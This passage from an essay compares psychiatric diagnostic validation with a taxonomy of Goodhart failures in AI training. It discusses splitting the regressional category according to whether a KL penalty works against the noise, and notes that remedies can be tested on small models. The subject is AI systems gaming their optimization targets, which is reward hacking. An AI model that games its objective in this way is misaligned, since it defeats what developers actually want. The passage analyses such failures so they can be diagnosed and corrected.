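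Such a system can take treatment into account without using it to define the categories. *The DSM validation method and its decision points* describes the kinds of evidence that the psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler proposed in 1980 for testing whether a diagnosis is sound. They include response to treatment, family history, personality before the illness and how stable the diagnosis is over time. Similarly, if two failures with the same Goodhart label consistently responded to different remedies, there would be reason to suspect that the label covers two things. The KL penalty already gives such a reason for dividing the regressional category, because it can work against light-tailed noise and fail against heavy-tailed noise.

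The comparison with psychiatry may overstate how much AI developers need a diagnosis. Unlike a psychiatrist, who can't copy a patient to compare drugs, a developer can try different remedies on copies of a small model and keep the one that works best, as Khalifa and colleagues did with their four remedies. Where such trials are cheap, the choice of taxonomy matters less. A good taxonomy would be most useful for the largest models, which cost too much to train repeatedly, and for failures too dangerous to reproduce on purpose.
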